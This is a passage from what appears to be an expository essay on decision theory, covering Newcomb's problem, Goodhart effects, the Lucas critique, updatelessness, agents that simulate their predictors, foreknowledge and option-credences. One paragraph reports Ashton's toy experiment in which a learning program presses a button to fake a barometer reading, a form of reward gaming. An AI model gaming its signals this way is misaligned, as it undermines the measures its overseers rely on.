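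Schwarz describes a predictor of this sort that needs no brain scanner. A player has taken a pill that stops her forming memories of the next few minutes. The experimenter tells her that he gave her the same pill, the same information and the same choice yesterday. The clear box holds $10. The opaque box holds $1,000 if she took only that box yesterday, and is empty otherwise. She has often seen him do this with other people, and he was right about them.

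If she could remember what she decided yesterday, she would know what was in the opaque box. Today's choice would give her no further evidence about it, and EDT would tell her to take the extra $10. Without that memory, her best evidence about yesterday's decision is the one she makes today on the same information.

The difference between these predictors therefore depends on what the player can learn before she chooses. If she can learn a fact that fully explains the link between the prediction and her choice, then under EDT the predictor's record no longer gives her a reason to take one box. FDT's advice doesn't depend on whether she learns anything.

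| View | Predictor tests for T, player doesn't know her result | Predictor tests for T, player knows her result | Predictor works through her reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | one box |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| FDT | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

Real predictors may fall between these cases, because they know some things about the player that she doesn't and miss others. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, works out how much extra knowledge the predictor needs. In this version, the predictor starts from the same prior beliefs as the player and has all her data, and possibly more. It calculates a probability ω that she will take one box, then tosses a biased coin that fills the opaque box with probability ω. Let *p* be her own probability that she will take one box, σ² the variance of ω as she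 sees it, *r* the sum in the clear box and *R* the sum that may be in the opaque one. She should expect more from one box, or at least as much, exactly when

*r* / *R* ≤ σ² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

The proof compares the chance of a full box given each choice. If she takes one box, high values of ω become more likely, and the chance of a full box rises from *p* to *p* + σ²/*p*. If she takes both, it falls to *p* − σ²/(1 − *p*). The difference between these two chances, σ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)), is the right-hand side of the inequality. Since *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of her choice by her own estimate, this is the share of her uncertainty about her choice that she expects the predictor's extra data to remove.

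If a predictor tests for T and the player doesn't know her result, ω is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Then σ² is 0.16 and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so the predictor removes 64% of her uncertainty. With the usual stakes, removing 0.1% would be enough to favour taking one box. Once she learns her result, she has the same data as the predictor, so σ² is zero and she should take both boxes. At the other extreme, a predictor that is almost never unsure what she will do removes nearly all her uncertainty, and she should take one box even if the opaque box might hold only slightly more than the clear one.

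Hoang uses ordinary conditional expectations, as EDT does, so followers of CDT won't find the theorem persuasive. Hoang also leaves open what happens when the player and the predictor each know things the other doesn't, but conjectures that taking one box would still be better if the predictor had more data.

A more important limit of the theorem, for predictors that model reasoning, is that it measures only their advantage in data. A person can know her own decision procedure and all its inputs without knowing what it will return until she runs it. Hoang notes that probability theory alone doesn't handle this kind of uncertainty. A predictor that has already run the procedure knows the result, even though it may have no data that the player lacks. Two-boxing because the predictor "knows no more than I do" would then be a mistake by EDT's own standard.

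### Four ways for a record to mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss predictors of choices, but their four kinds of Goodhart effect apply to them too.

Because of the regressional effect, a good record can be a poor guide to later predictions even before anyone has reacted to one. If 1,000 people each forecast ten choices by tossing a coin, about one of them will get all ten right. Someone who hires the forecaster with the best record is selecting for luck, and that forecaster's next ten forecasts will probably be right about half the time.

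An extremal effect occurs when the predictor's record comes from people or situations unlike the present ones. Hoang suggests that a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students might become very good at predicting what current students will say. But that experience may be a poor guide to a student who has just read about screening off. An extremal effect also occurs when the laboratory publishes everyone's results. T no longer goes with one-boxing among people who know whether they have it, even though nobody has tampered with the test or tried to fool the predictor.

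Suppose a clinic intervenes by giving T to everyone, and the new carriers behave like the old ones. The predictor now fills every box, and 90% of people take only the opaque one, so its accuracy is still 90%. But a player who knows about the clinic knows her box is full whatever she does. The intervention has removed the correlation between her choice and the prediction that gave her a reason to take one box, so she should take both, even by EDT's standard.

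Another causal effect comes from changing a reading without changing what it measures. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2021) built a toy problem in which a dog checks a barometer before deciding whether to wear its coat. The dog can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high" without affecting the weather. Ashton trained two standard learning programs to play the dog, ten times each, without letting them see the real air pressure. In all ten runs, one program learned to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat. The other learned to wait for a genuine high reading, and earned about twice as much reward on average. Ashton suspects that the first program mixed its memories of genuine high readings with memories of ones it had produced. According to CDT, a player who takes one box in order to have had T all along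 is making the same mistake as the first program.

A player can gain by fooling the predictor, whereas the dog fools only itself, so this effect is adversarial. Suppose the predictor detects T with a questionnaire the day before the choice. A man without T copies the answers that people with T usually give, finds the opaque box full, and takes both boxes. He leaves with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000. If everyone without T does this and everyone takes both boxes, the predictor's accuracy falls to zero. If players only knew their own trait and didn't fake it, accuracy could fall no lower than 50%. As with the cobra bounty, the reward creates the incentive to fake, because the million dollars makes faking the trait worthwhile.

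Faking doesn't help someone already standing in front of the boxes. It also wouldn't work against a predictor that modelled the man's reasoning, because it would predict his plan.

### When relying on a proxy does harm

A predictor's record can collapse without making the players worse off. In the original population, the average player leaves with $500,500. When everyone knows their test result and takes both boxes, the average rises to $501,000, because the same people find the million as before and everyone now also takes the thousand. Whoever pays for the boxes is worse off, spending $500 more per person and no longer learning who would have taken only one.

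In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when maximising a proxy leaves its user worse off by the user's own standards. In Neth's model, several features of a situation matter, the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on those features could raise the proxy instead.

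Whether maximising a proxy that leaves out some features does harm depends on two conditions. Under the weaker one, Minimal Balance, the best possible situations all keep at least one uncounted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't give the best result, though it may still be an improvement. Under Actual Balance, some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and any situation with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy is then eventually worse than leaving things alone.

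Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*, whose true value is their sum. Neither can be negative, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can't exceed 20. The sum is highest, at about 6.64, when the two features are equal. Someone who maximises *x* alone ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each.

An employer who hires people predicted to be trustworthy could gain or lose by selecting ever harder on the signs of trustworthiness it checks. If candidates were already fairly reliable when nobody was checking, this would encourage them to neglect that reliability. If they weren't, the employer might still benefit. Neth proves only where the process ends, and the model doesn't include people who react strategically, so the employer can't use the result to decide when to stop.

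### Goodhart, Lucas and the central bank

Goodhart's original remark was about statistical patterns that someone tries to use for control, and he didn't say that every measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant note that people have since stretched his claim, and the closely related Lucas critique, to cover much more.

In his 1976 critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical model fitted under one government policy can't be trusted to show what a different policy would do, because people's decisions depend partly on what policy they expect. Suppose unemployment is normally 6%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point, because firms and workers have agreed wages that turn out to be low. If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, unemployment falls to 5%. Past figures would show high inflation going with low unemployment. But if the government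 aims for 4% every year, people come to expect it and agree wages to match. Unemployment returns to 6%, and inflation stays at 4%.

Here the government is like the predictor that tests for T, because both rely on a pattern that held only while people had no reason to behave differently. Lucas's remedy was to model how people make decisions in order to predict how they would respond to a new policy. A predictor that models a player's reasoning has the same advantage over one that tests for T, since it can take account of how she responds to what she has learned.

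Lucas's argument drew on the theory of rational expectations. The Minneapolis Fed's *Monetary policy cannot systematically stimulate the economy to lower unemployment rates* describes this as an assumption that people tend to use all the important information available, including what they know about government policy, and tend not to repeat past mistakes. If so, the public predicts well what the government will do. Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter applied Newcomb's problem to government policy in 1982, and Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem".

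In this comparison, the government is the player and the public is the predictor. The public forms its expectations and agrees on wages, and then the government decides whether to expand the money supply.

| | The public expected no expansion | The public expected expansion |
|---|---|---|
| The government doesn't expand | stable prices, normal employment | stable prices, higher unemployment |
| The government expands | some inflation, higher employment | high inflation, normal employment |

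A government that minds unemployment more than inflation does better by expanding, whatever the public has predicted, just as the player does better by taking both boxes, whatever the predictor has predicted. But if the public predicts well, a government that expands usually gets high inflation and no extra jobs, while one that doesn't expand usually gets stable prices and normal employment. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can fail to get the best result even if it makes the best choice in every period, given the situation at the time. They argued that this happens because economic planning is "a game against rational economic agents" rather than a game against nature.

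Under EDT, whether a government should act like a one-boxer depends on how the public makes its forecast. If people extrapolate from past growth in the money supply, which the government can also see, those figures screen off its choice from the forecast, and a surprise expansion will work until people change how they forecast. If people instead reason through the decision as the government would, past figures don't screen off its choice.

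Unlike the player in front of the boxes, the government can often use surveys and bond prices to find out roughly what the public expects before it acts. If it learns the public's forecast this way, its own choice gives it no further evidence about that forecast, so EDT agrees with CDT that the government should expand. A public that understands this will expect inflation from the start.

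## What if you can work out the prediction before you choose?

A government can usually find out only roughly what the public has predicted. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the player learns exactly what the predictor predicted. She sees whether the large box, the one that may hold the million, is full before she takes it alone or takes both.

A loose statement of this puzzle contradicts itself. Suppose the predictor fills the large box exactly when it predicts that the player will take only that box. Suppose also that she takes both boxes if she sees the million and only the large box if she sees that it is empty. If the predictor expects her to take one box, it fills the large box and she takes both. If it expects her to take both, it leaves the large box empty and she takes only that box, giving up $1,000. Either prediction is wrong, so we can't also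 stipulate that the predictor is right 99% of the time. The same problem arises outside puzzles when people read a forecast and then defy it.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes two ways to avoid this problem. The philosopher Christopher Meacham barred agents from following such policies. The paper favours changing what the predictor forecasts. The predictor now forecasts what the player would do if she saw the million, and fills the large box if she would take only that box. The contrary player would take both, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. She then takes the empty box alone, but this doesn't make the prediction wrong, because it was about what she would do if the box were full.

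Their diagrams show why this works. An ordinary causal graph has one node for each event. A mechanised graph adds a second node for the rule that produces the event, and for a choice, that rule is the player's policy. With transparent boxes, an arrow runs from the prediction to the choice, because the player looks before choosing. If the prediction also depended on the choice, a second arrow would run back and form a loop, which these graphs don't allow. If the prediction depends on the policy instead, there is no loop, and any degree of accuracy is compatible with any policy. The difficulty also affects purely statistical claims, since it is equally false of a population of contrary players that 99% of one-boxers find the million and 99% of two-boxers don't.

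The repaired puzzle gives each of the four possible policies a definite value. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate about what a player would do if they saw the million.

| Policy | Chance that the large box is full | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box either way | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take one if it is full, both if it is empty | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take both either way | 1% | $11,000 |
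| Take both if it is full, one if it is empty | 1% | $10,010 |

EDT and CDT don't compare policies in this way. Once the player sees the million, both theories recommend taking both boxes, as they did for the player who knew his test result. Their followers therefore average $11,000, and beforehand they would pay to bind themselves to the second policy. MacDermott and his colleagues point out that acting as if already bound takes two changes. The player has to choose a policy instead of an act, and rank the policies without using what she has seen. The first change does nothing by itself, because someone who knows that the box is full will rank policies by the act each prescribes for a full box.

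They call the combination "updatelessness", since the player doesn't update on her observation. Updateless versions of EDT and CDT also leave the $1,000 behind, while a version of FDT that does update takes both boxes. So FDT advises leaving the $1,000 because it ignores the observation, and its special treatment of predictors that model the player's reasoning makes no difference.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent gives up nothing by choosing policies, because it can always pick one that makes full use of its observations, whereas an agent that always updates can't pick one that ignores them. They suggest that the policy-choosing agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really observing something or was only part of someone's prediction of its response. This is hard to accept for a player who is looking at a million dollars and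 another thousand. The $990,010 is an average over everyone with her policy, and she may care only about the money in front of her. Schwarz's blackmail victim is in the same position once the threat has arrived.

### Agent simulates predictor

A player can also learn the prediction by calculating it, without looking into any box. Gary Drescher raised this problem, and Vladimir Slepnev wrote it up for an online forum in 2011. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page now collects later attempts to solve it. The large box is opaque again. The player is a program with a great deal of computing power, and she has the code of the predictor, a program with much less. The predictor can't run her from start to finish, but it can reason about her in general terms, just as a person can know that a chess computer will beat him without knowing which moves it will make.

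The reasoning goes as follows.

1. The player runs the predictor's program and reads its output.
2. Nothing she does now can change the output of that program, so she holds it fixed while comparing her options.
3. By the dominance argument, taking both boxes then gets her $1,000 more than taking one.
4. She will therefore take both boxes whatever the output is. The predictor can work this out without running her, because the argument is short and doesn't depend on the details of her program.
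5. The predictor outputs "both boxes" and leaves the large box empty, and she gets $1,000.

The prediction is correct, and the player has made no arithmetic mistake. But a player without enough computing power to run the predictor might have taken one box and received $1,000,000, so the extra computing power has cost her $999,000.

Ignoring her observations wouldn't help, because she hasn't observed anything. The prediction follows from the predictor's code, just as 7336 follows from 6288 + 1048. An updateless agent ignores what it sees, but it normally uses all the mathematics it can do to rank its policies, and here that includes working out the prediction.

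The output isn't settled, since it depends on how she would respond to it, but that doesn't help her after step 1. If she has already calculated that the predictor's output is "both boxes", taking one box gets her nothing. She needed to be a player who takes one box whatever she calculates, and the predictor needed to be able to detect this.

Slepnev also devised a game in which the weaker side profits from the same weakness. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. For example, if they write 4 and 3, they get $4 and $3, but if both write 6, they get nothing.

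Soares and Fallenstein describe a match between a human and an agent that can simulate him completely. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. The human doesn't understand UDT, but he has heard that it predicts very well. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. He writes 9 and the agent writes 1. (Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.)

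Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can do worse by predicting better. Even if both players write their numbers at the same moment, the human is like the Stackelberg firm that moves first, because the agent takes his number as given and he doesn't take the agent's as given. His intelligence has little to do with it, since a rock with "9" painted on it would also win $9 from an opponent who could read it.

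### Making the prediction impossible to derive

One proposed repair is meant to stop the player from reaching step 1. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) adapts it from a proof in the theory of computation that no program can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a universal predictor existed, anyone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. A diagonal step is a similar rule for an agent, which makes it do the opposite of any prediction of its act that it derives. In Slepnev's problem, the rule is meant to keep the agent from deriving the weak predictor's output. Nesov also used it to keep an agent from proving its own action.

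For this purpose, the predictor has to spend its limited time looking for a proof that the player will take one box. If it finds one, it predicts "one box", and otherwise it predicts "both boxes". The player adopts the rule that she takes both boxes if she derives, within the first *M* steps of her reasoning, that the prediction is "one box".

If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, she can't derive within *M* steps that the predictor says "one box", so she will never have to apply this rule. If she did derive it, the predictor would have proved that she takes one box, but her rule would make her take both, so the proof would have a false conclusion. She may still be able to derive that if she takes one box, the predictor says "one box". That is enough to make one-boxing look better, and she can act on it at once. Her reasoning is then so short that the weak predictor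 may be able to follow it and prove that she takes one box.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that if the predictor outputs "one box", a proof of this exists, because the player can write out the predictor's whole computation step by step. A player who searches all proofs up to a sufficient length must find it. The diagonal step could prevent this only by making the predictor give a different output. Nesov replied that the player decides before she gets that far, since *M* is much smaller than the number of steps she could carry out.

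This reply answers the objection, but the repair depends heavily on the player not using her advantage. She does well by deciding as a much weaker player would. Nesov didn't prove that she and the predictor would both arrive at "one box", and listed this as an open problem.

Dai also asked how an agent can know which parts of the world are opponents whose outputs it should keep itself from deriving. Nesov had no full answer, and said that the post collected uses of one trick and didn't offer a complete decision procedure. He suggested that an agent should perhaps try to keep all sorts of facts underivable unless it first assumes something about its own act. A fact that it can derive only on such an assumption is a good candidate for a fact that it controls. But an agent can't make the sum of two numbers underivable by threatening to act strangely if it works out the answer, and nobody has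 said exactly which facts an agent can make underivable this way.

### More computing power or stronger axioms

Another approach distinguishes two ways in which one program can be better than another at predicting. It can run for longer, or it can start from stronger axioms. abramdemski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes the usual version of the problem for agents that act on proofs, in which the agent has more computing power and the predictor has the stronger axioms. (The name is the forum handle of Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*.)

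The standard examples of weaker and stronger axioms are Peano arithmetic, which covers the whole numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, but Peano arithmetic can't prove this about itself or about ZFC. The agent searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, and so on through the smaller payoffs. It performs the first act for which it finds a proof.

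Suppose the agent uses Peano arithmetic with no limit on proof length, while the predictor uses ZFC but searches only fairly short proofs. Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any computation that finishes, including the predictor's. If the predictor fills the large box, the agent can prove that taking both boxes gets $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the predictor leaves the large box empty, the best outcome the agent can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so it again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor finds it and leaves the large box empty.

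With the two systems exchanged, the agent looks for short proofs in ZFC and the predictor searches without limit in Peano arithmetic. The agent can no longer trace the predictor's search. But ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so the agent has a short proof that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does. It follows that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. The agent can't prove that either act leads to more, so it takes one box. The predictor traces the agent's short search, confirms this, and fills the box.

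The agent succeeds in the second arrangement because it trusts the predictor but can't work out the prediction before choosing. This doesn't solve the original problem, in which it can. The agent that fails may be right to take both boxes, because an agent limited to Peano arithmetic can't prove that the predictor's axioms are sound and so has no guarantee that the predictor is accurate. This defense doesn't cover the agents in Demski's post, which learn from experience which proof systems to trust. Given enough computing time, such an agent comes to trust the stronger system too. The original difficulty then returns, because the agent knows that the predictor is reliable and can also calculate the prediction.

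### Choosing a policy before calculating

Demski's proposal lets the agent calculate the prediction, but only after it has decided how to respond to it. The agent contains a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved and improves them the longer it runs. At an early stage, *f*(*n*), the agent uses the inductor's probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor to a much later stage, *n*, and applies the policy to what it has learned by then. For example, if *f*(*n*) is the natural logarithm of *n*, an agent that will run to stage 1,000,000 chooses its policy at about stage 14.

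The predictor stops at a stage between these two, so the finished agent can calculate the prediction exactly, and the predictor can still calculate which policy the agent chose. At the early stage, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction, but it can already expect the box to be full if its policy is to take one box. So it chooses that policy and keeps to it after calculating that the box is full. In effect, it has turned the problem into the one with transparent boxes and followed the second policy in the table.

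The agent may even gain slightly from knowing the predictor's method. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can choose a policy of taking one box just over 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise. With the usual sums, that raises its average payoff to about $1,000,050. If the money in the box rises in proportion to the predictor's confidence, the agent does best to take one box every time.

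The method depends on choosing the policy at the right time. If the agent chooses too late, it already knows the prediction and takes both boxes. If it chooses too early, its probabilities are close to arbitrary, and it may commit to something foolish. abramdemski calls the method "just a dirty trick" and gives no rule for choosing *f*. The results describe the agent's long-run behavior as *n* grows, and the agent takes longer to reach that behavior when *f* grows more slowly.

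The right time to choose a policy also differs from problem to problem. In one of the post's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. To plant flowers for this reason, it has to choose its policy before it knows that it exists. There may be no such time if its axioms describe the agent itself or if it starts with sensory input. For example, Schwarz's unhappy father could hardly have chosen a policy on having children before knowing that he had been born.

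Richard Ngo suggested in the comments that an even earlier stage could decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that more stages give more protection against learning something too soon, but leave more of the decision to a chooser that knows very little. He thinks no general solution exists, because an agent would have to know which information to ignore before considering it, and it could know this only if it had already thought about that information or happened to start with the right beliefs. This seems right as an objection to a fully general method, but a rule of thumb might still be good enough for the predictors an agent is likely to meet.

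Choosing a policy early also helps only if the other side's move depends on that policy. In the number game, an agent might commit to writing 5 whatever its opponent writes, and an opponent who could work this out would write 5 as well. But Slepnev's human has only heard that the agent predicts well. He writes 9 regardless of the agent's policy, so if the agent always writes 5, both get nothing. The agent's best move against him is to write 1, however early it decides.

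A recent set of experiments might look like a test of these ideas. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learning program that considers a set of possible worlds and picks the policy with the best worst-case result. They ran it on a small Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chose a probability *p* of taking one box. The predictor read that probability directly and, with accuracy α, predicted one-boxing with probability

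α*p* + (1 − α)(1 − *p*)

The agent's average payoff is therefore ten times this probability, plus 1 − *p* for the times it also takes the clear box. Raising *p* increases the average when 10(2α − 1) is greater than 1, or when α is above 0.55. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns an average of $9, and always taking both earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program took one box when α was above 0.55 and both when it was below, and it earned the best possible average.

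These experiments don't test what happens when an agent can simulate its predictor. The predictor received the agent's policy as input, so it didn't need to reason about a stronger program, and the agent never calculated a prediction before choosing. Aryal and colleagues also gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result confirms that a program will take one box if it ranks policies and correctly represents how the prediction depends on them, but it doesn't show how the program could keep to that ranking after working out the prediction.

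### Knowing the result of the choice

A player who has seen or calculated the prediction learns about the contents of a box, which her act doesn't cause. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow asks what someone should do if she instead learns in advance about the consequences of her act. Gallow uses "foreknowledge" to mean a belief caused by the future event it is about. It comes from an oracle, perhaps a time traveller, who reports the future as reliably as an ordinary witness reports the past.

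In the simplest case, someone can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. The oracle says it will land tails, so she shouldn't bet. But on some versions of CDT, she should use the coin's objective chances to work out what would happen if she bet. If the chances are still 50-50, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, whatever the oracle says. Some philosophers respond that the oracle's report must have changed the chances. Gallow instead holds fixed how the coin lands, as well as its chances, because betting has no effect on the toss. She knows it lands tails, so the bet is worth −$50.

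This remedy isn't available when the act affects the outcome. A pauper going into battle tomorrow has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would cost his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Surviving with his savings is worth 11 to him, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1, and dying without them 0. It may seem that he should keep his money, since he will survive whatever he does.

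Gallow answers that the pauper knows that he will survive, but not that he will survive whatever he does. If he is in fact going to buy armour, the armour is probably what saves him. Without it, he would have had a 10% chance of 11 and a 90% chance of 1, which is worth 2. If he is in fact going to go without, he will survive anyway, and buying armour would only have cost him his savings and exposed him to a 10% risk of death, which is worth 9. Let *c* be his probability that he will buy it. The CDT values are then

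buying: 10*c* + 9(1 − *c*) = 9 + *c*

not buying: 2*c* + 11(1 − *c*) = 11 − 9*c*

Buying is better than not buying if *c* is above 1/5 and worse if it is below. Under CDT, he should therefore choose whichever option he already thinks sufficiently likely. Under EDT, he should not buy, because surviving with his savings is worth 11 and surviving without them is worth 10.

Comparing policies gives a different result. A pauper who would always buy armour survives nine times out of ten, so he hears good news from the oracle nine times out of ten, while one who would never buy it hears good news only one time in ten. Before the oracle speaks, always buying is worth 9 and never buying is worth 2. A follower of EDT who hears the good news and keeps his money is like someone who sees the million and takes both boxes. Both do well on that occasion, but people who would choose this way rarely hear the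 good news or see the million.

In another of Gallow's cases, whichever option the person expects to choose is worse than the other by CDT's standards. She must flip either a black coin, which lands heads two times in three, or a white coin, which lands tails two times in three. If she flips the black coin, she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If she flips the white coin, she wins and loses nothing. The oracle says that the coin she flips will land tails. If she expects to flip the black coin, she expects to lose $90, so CDT favors the white one. If she expects to flip the white coin, the oracle's report is about that coin and gives her no information about the black one, so CDT favors the black coin, which would be worth $30 on average. Gallow thinks this kind of instability is a real defect of CDT, but an old one that also appears without an oracle.

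Foreknowledge can also lead people to treat an act as a means to something it can't affect. Suppose two sisters each have an unopened Christmas gift, and one gift contains a toy while the other contains coal. One sister can put a sticker on either gift, and an oracle tells her that the gift she puts it on contains the toy. EDT tells her to put it on her own, and Christopher Hitchcock's revised causal theory agrees. Gallow says she has no reason to prefer either gift, because the sticker doesn't move the toy. Anyone who could see inside the gifts would think it pointless to pay for the right to choose where the sticker goes.

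The person may also become unable to rely on the oracle's report while she deliberates. Suppose that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, that almost nothing else blackens them, and that the oracle tells someone that her lungs will blacken. According to the philosopher Reuben Stern's theory, she should smoke, since the damage will happen anyway. Gallow replies that if she smokes, smoking causes the damage. If she finds herself not smoking, she has good evidence that the oracle was wrong or that she misheard.

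Gallow applies the same reasoning to a person who can take either $1 or $100 and hears from the oracle that she will take the $1. She should take the $100. If the oracle is right, she will take the $1 and knows this beforehand, but only because she is going to choose badly. If she had taken the $100, the oracle would have said something else or been mistaken, so she wouldn't have known that she was going to take the $1.

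## Can you assign a probability to your own choice while making it?

Gallow's advice to the pauper depends on *c*, the pauper's probability that he will buy armour. Fusco's answer to Elga also assumes that people can have such probabilities while still deciding. A credence is a degree of belief, and an option-credence is the probability that a deliberating agent gives to one of its options.

Wolfgang Spohn (in a 1977 paper) and Isaac Levi (in several later works) argued against option-credences, the probabilities a person assigns to her own options while deliberating. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. On this view, a diner deciding between red and white wine shouldn't be 60% sure that she will choose red, though her companion can be, and she could have been that morning. If Spohn and Levi are right, she has no forecast of her choice, however vague, that could stand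 in for it.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak thesis from a strong one. Under the weak thesis, a person who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of one or zero. Under the strong thesis, she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that he held a different weak thesis, that she must regard each option as something she might really do. An option can have zero probability and still be possible in this sense. Similarly, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of that is zero.

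The strong thesis also applies to anything that correlates with the choice. Suppose a player faces a 99% accurate predictor and is 75% sure that the opaque box is full. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(one box) = (0.75 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) ≈ 0.76

So if she can't have a probability for taking one box, she can't have one for the contents either. This doesn't affect the dominance argument, which works whatever the probability of a full box. But the pauper can no longer compare his options under CDT. Without *c*, he knows only that buying armour is worth between 9 and 10 and that not buying it is worth between 2 and 11.

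EDT may seem to be in trouble too, because textbooks define P(*s* | *a*) as P(*s* and *a*) divided by P(*a*), and P(*a*) is an option-credence. Rabinowicz answers that a player can be 99% sure the box is full if she takes only that box, without having any view about how likely she is to do so. Levi objects that Newcomb's problem usually gives the predictor's accuracy the other way round, as the probability of a choice given a prediction. To reverse it, the player needs a probability for each prediction, and these determine her option-credences. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. That conclusion seems hasty, since a puzzle can state how often the predictor is right about one-boxers and about two-boxers. But a puzzle that gave 99% in both directions would commit the player to a probability of exactly one half for each option.

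### Betting on what you are about to do

The main argument for the strong thesis starts from a standard way of measuring belief. If a bet returns $100 if it rains, and someone would either buy or sell it for $45, her betting rate for rain is 45/100. Many theorists identify this rate with her probability of rain.

Suppose she is choosing between two acts, A and B, and A is worth $10 more to her than B. Before she chooses, someone offers her one of these bets on B.

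| Price | Return if she does B | Net gain | Price ÷ return | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $24 | $12 | 0.50 | takes the bet and does B |
| $108 | $120 | $12 | 0.90 | takes the bet and does B |
| $5 | $10 | $5 | 0.50 | refuses the bet and does A |
| $1 | $6 | $5 | 0.17 | refuses the bet and does A |

A net gain of $12 makes B worth $2 more than A, so she takes the bet and chooses B to win it. A net gain of $5 still leaves B worth $5 less than A, so she refuses that bet. These decisions show only how much she prefers A to B. If they measured a probability for B, taking the bet with the $12 gain would show that it was at least 0.90, and refusing the one with the $5 gain would show that it was at most 0.17, which is impossible. Spohn's argument, as Rabinowicz reconstructs it, is that she therefore has no betting rate for B, and so no probability for it.

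Rabinowicz objects that she should pay $108 only if she is sure she will then do B. The argument seems to assume that she is certain she will act rationally. If she can also work out which act is rational, she is certain of what she will do, which the weak thesis rules out.

He then repairs the argument so that she only needs to think she would probably do B after taking a generous bet on it. The offer of the bet then raises her probability for B, so her response can't measure the probability she had before the offer. This version may also rule out predicting later choices, which Levi allows, because a bet on what she will do next week would also give her a reason to do it. To avoid this, we can imagine that she forgets each bet as soon as she makes it. But if she chooses the bet and the act at the same moment, she has no time to forget.

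Rabinowicz therefore accepts that people have no ordinary betting rates for their current options. He concludes that betting rates don't always measure belief, and that people may have option-credences anyway. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, likewise blames a flawed model of how to measure belief. He thinks option-credences are hard to measure, but that this doesn't make them incoherent.

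Rabinowicz also suggests a way to measure these probabilities in principle. The person agrees to a price for a bet on B without any idea whether she will have to buy or sell the bet. If her probability for B is 0.3 and the bet returns $10, it is worth $3 to her. At $4 she might have to overpay, and at $2 she might have to sell for too little. So if she judges the agreement by its worst expected result, she accepts only at $3.

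Even this bet can influence the act it is about. He says that the agreement gives her no new reason to do B or to avoid it, but by the same cautious rule, it gives her a reason to avoid B. She loses $7 if she does B and turns out to be the seller, but only $3 if she doesn't do B and turns out to be the buyer.

### Levi's version of the argument

Levi treats the bet and the act as a single decision. Suppose an agent prefers act A to act B and is offered a bet that pays $100 if she does A. She has four options, since she can do either act with or without the bet. If the bet costs less than $100, her best option is to take it and do A, and even at $100 she loses nothing by doing so. Her betting rate for A is therefore 1. If that is also her probability for A, she is certain that she will do A, and by Levi's weak thesis B isn't an available option.

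The same reasoning applies to every choice. Anyone with option-credences would find that only her best options were available, so the principles of rational choice would never rule out an available option. Levi thinks they must sometimes do so, and he therefore rejects option-credences.

Rabinowicz replies that the agent's willingness to take the bet together with A doesn't show what she would pay for the bet on its own. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but she shouldn't accelerate if she isn't sure she will change lanes. Levi answers that, by assumption, the agent can simply choose to take the bet and do A, so she has no such doubts. If she considers the bet on its own, with A outside her control, she isn't deliberating about A and can bet on it like anyone else.

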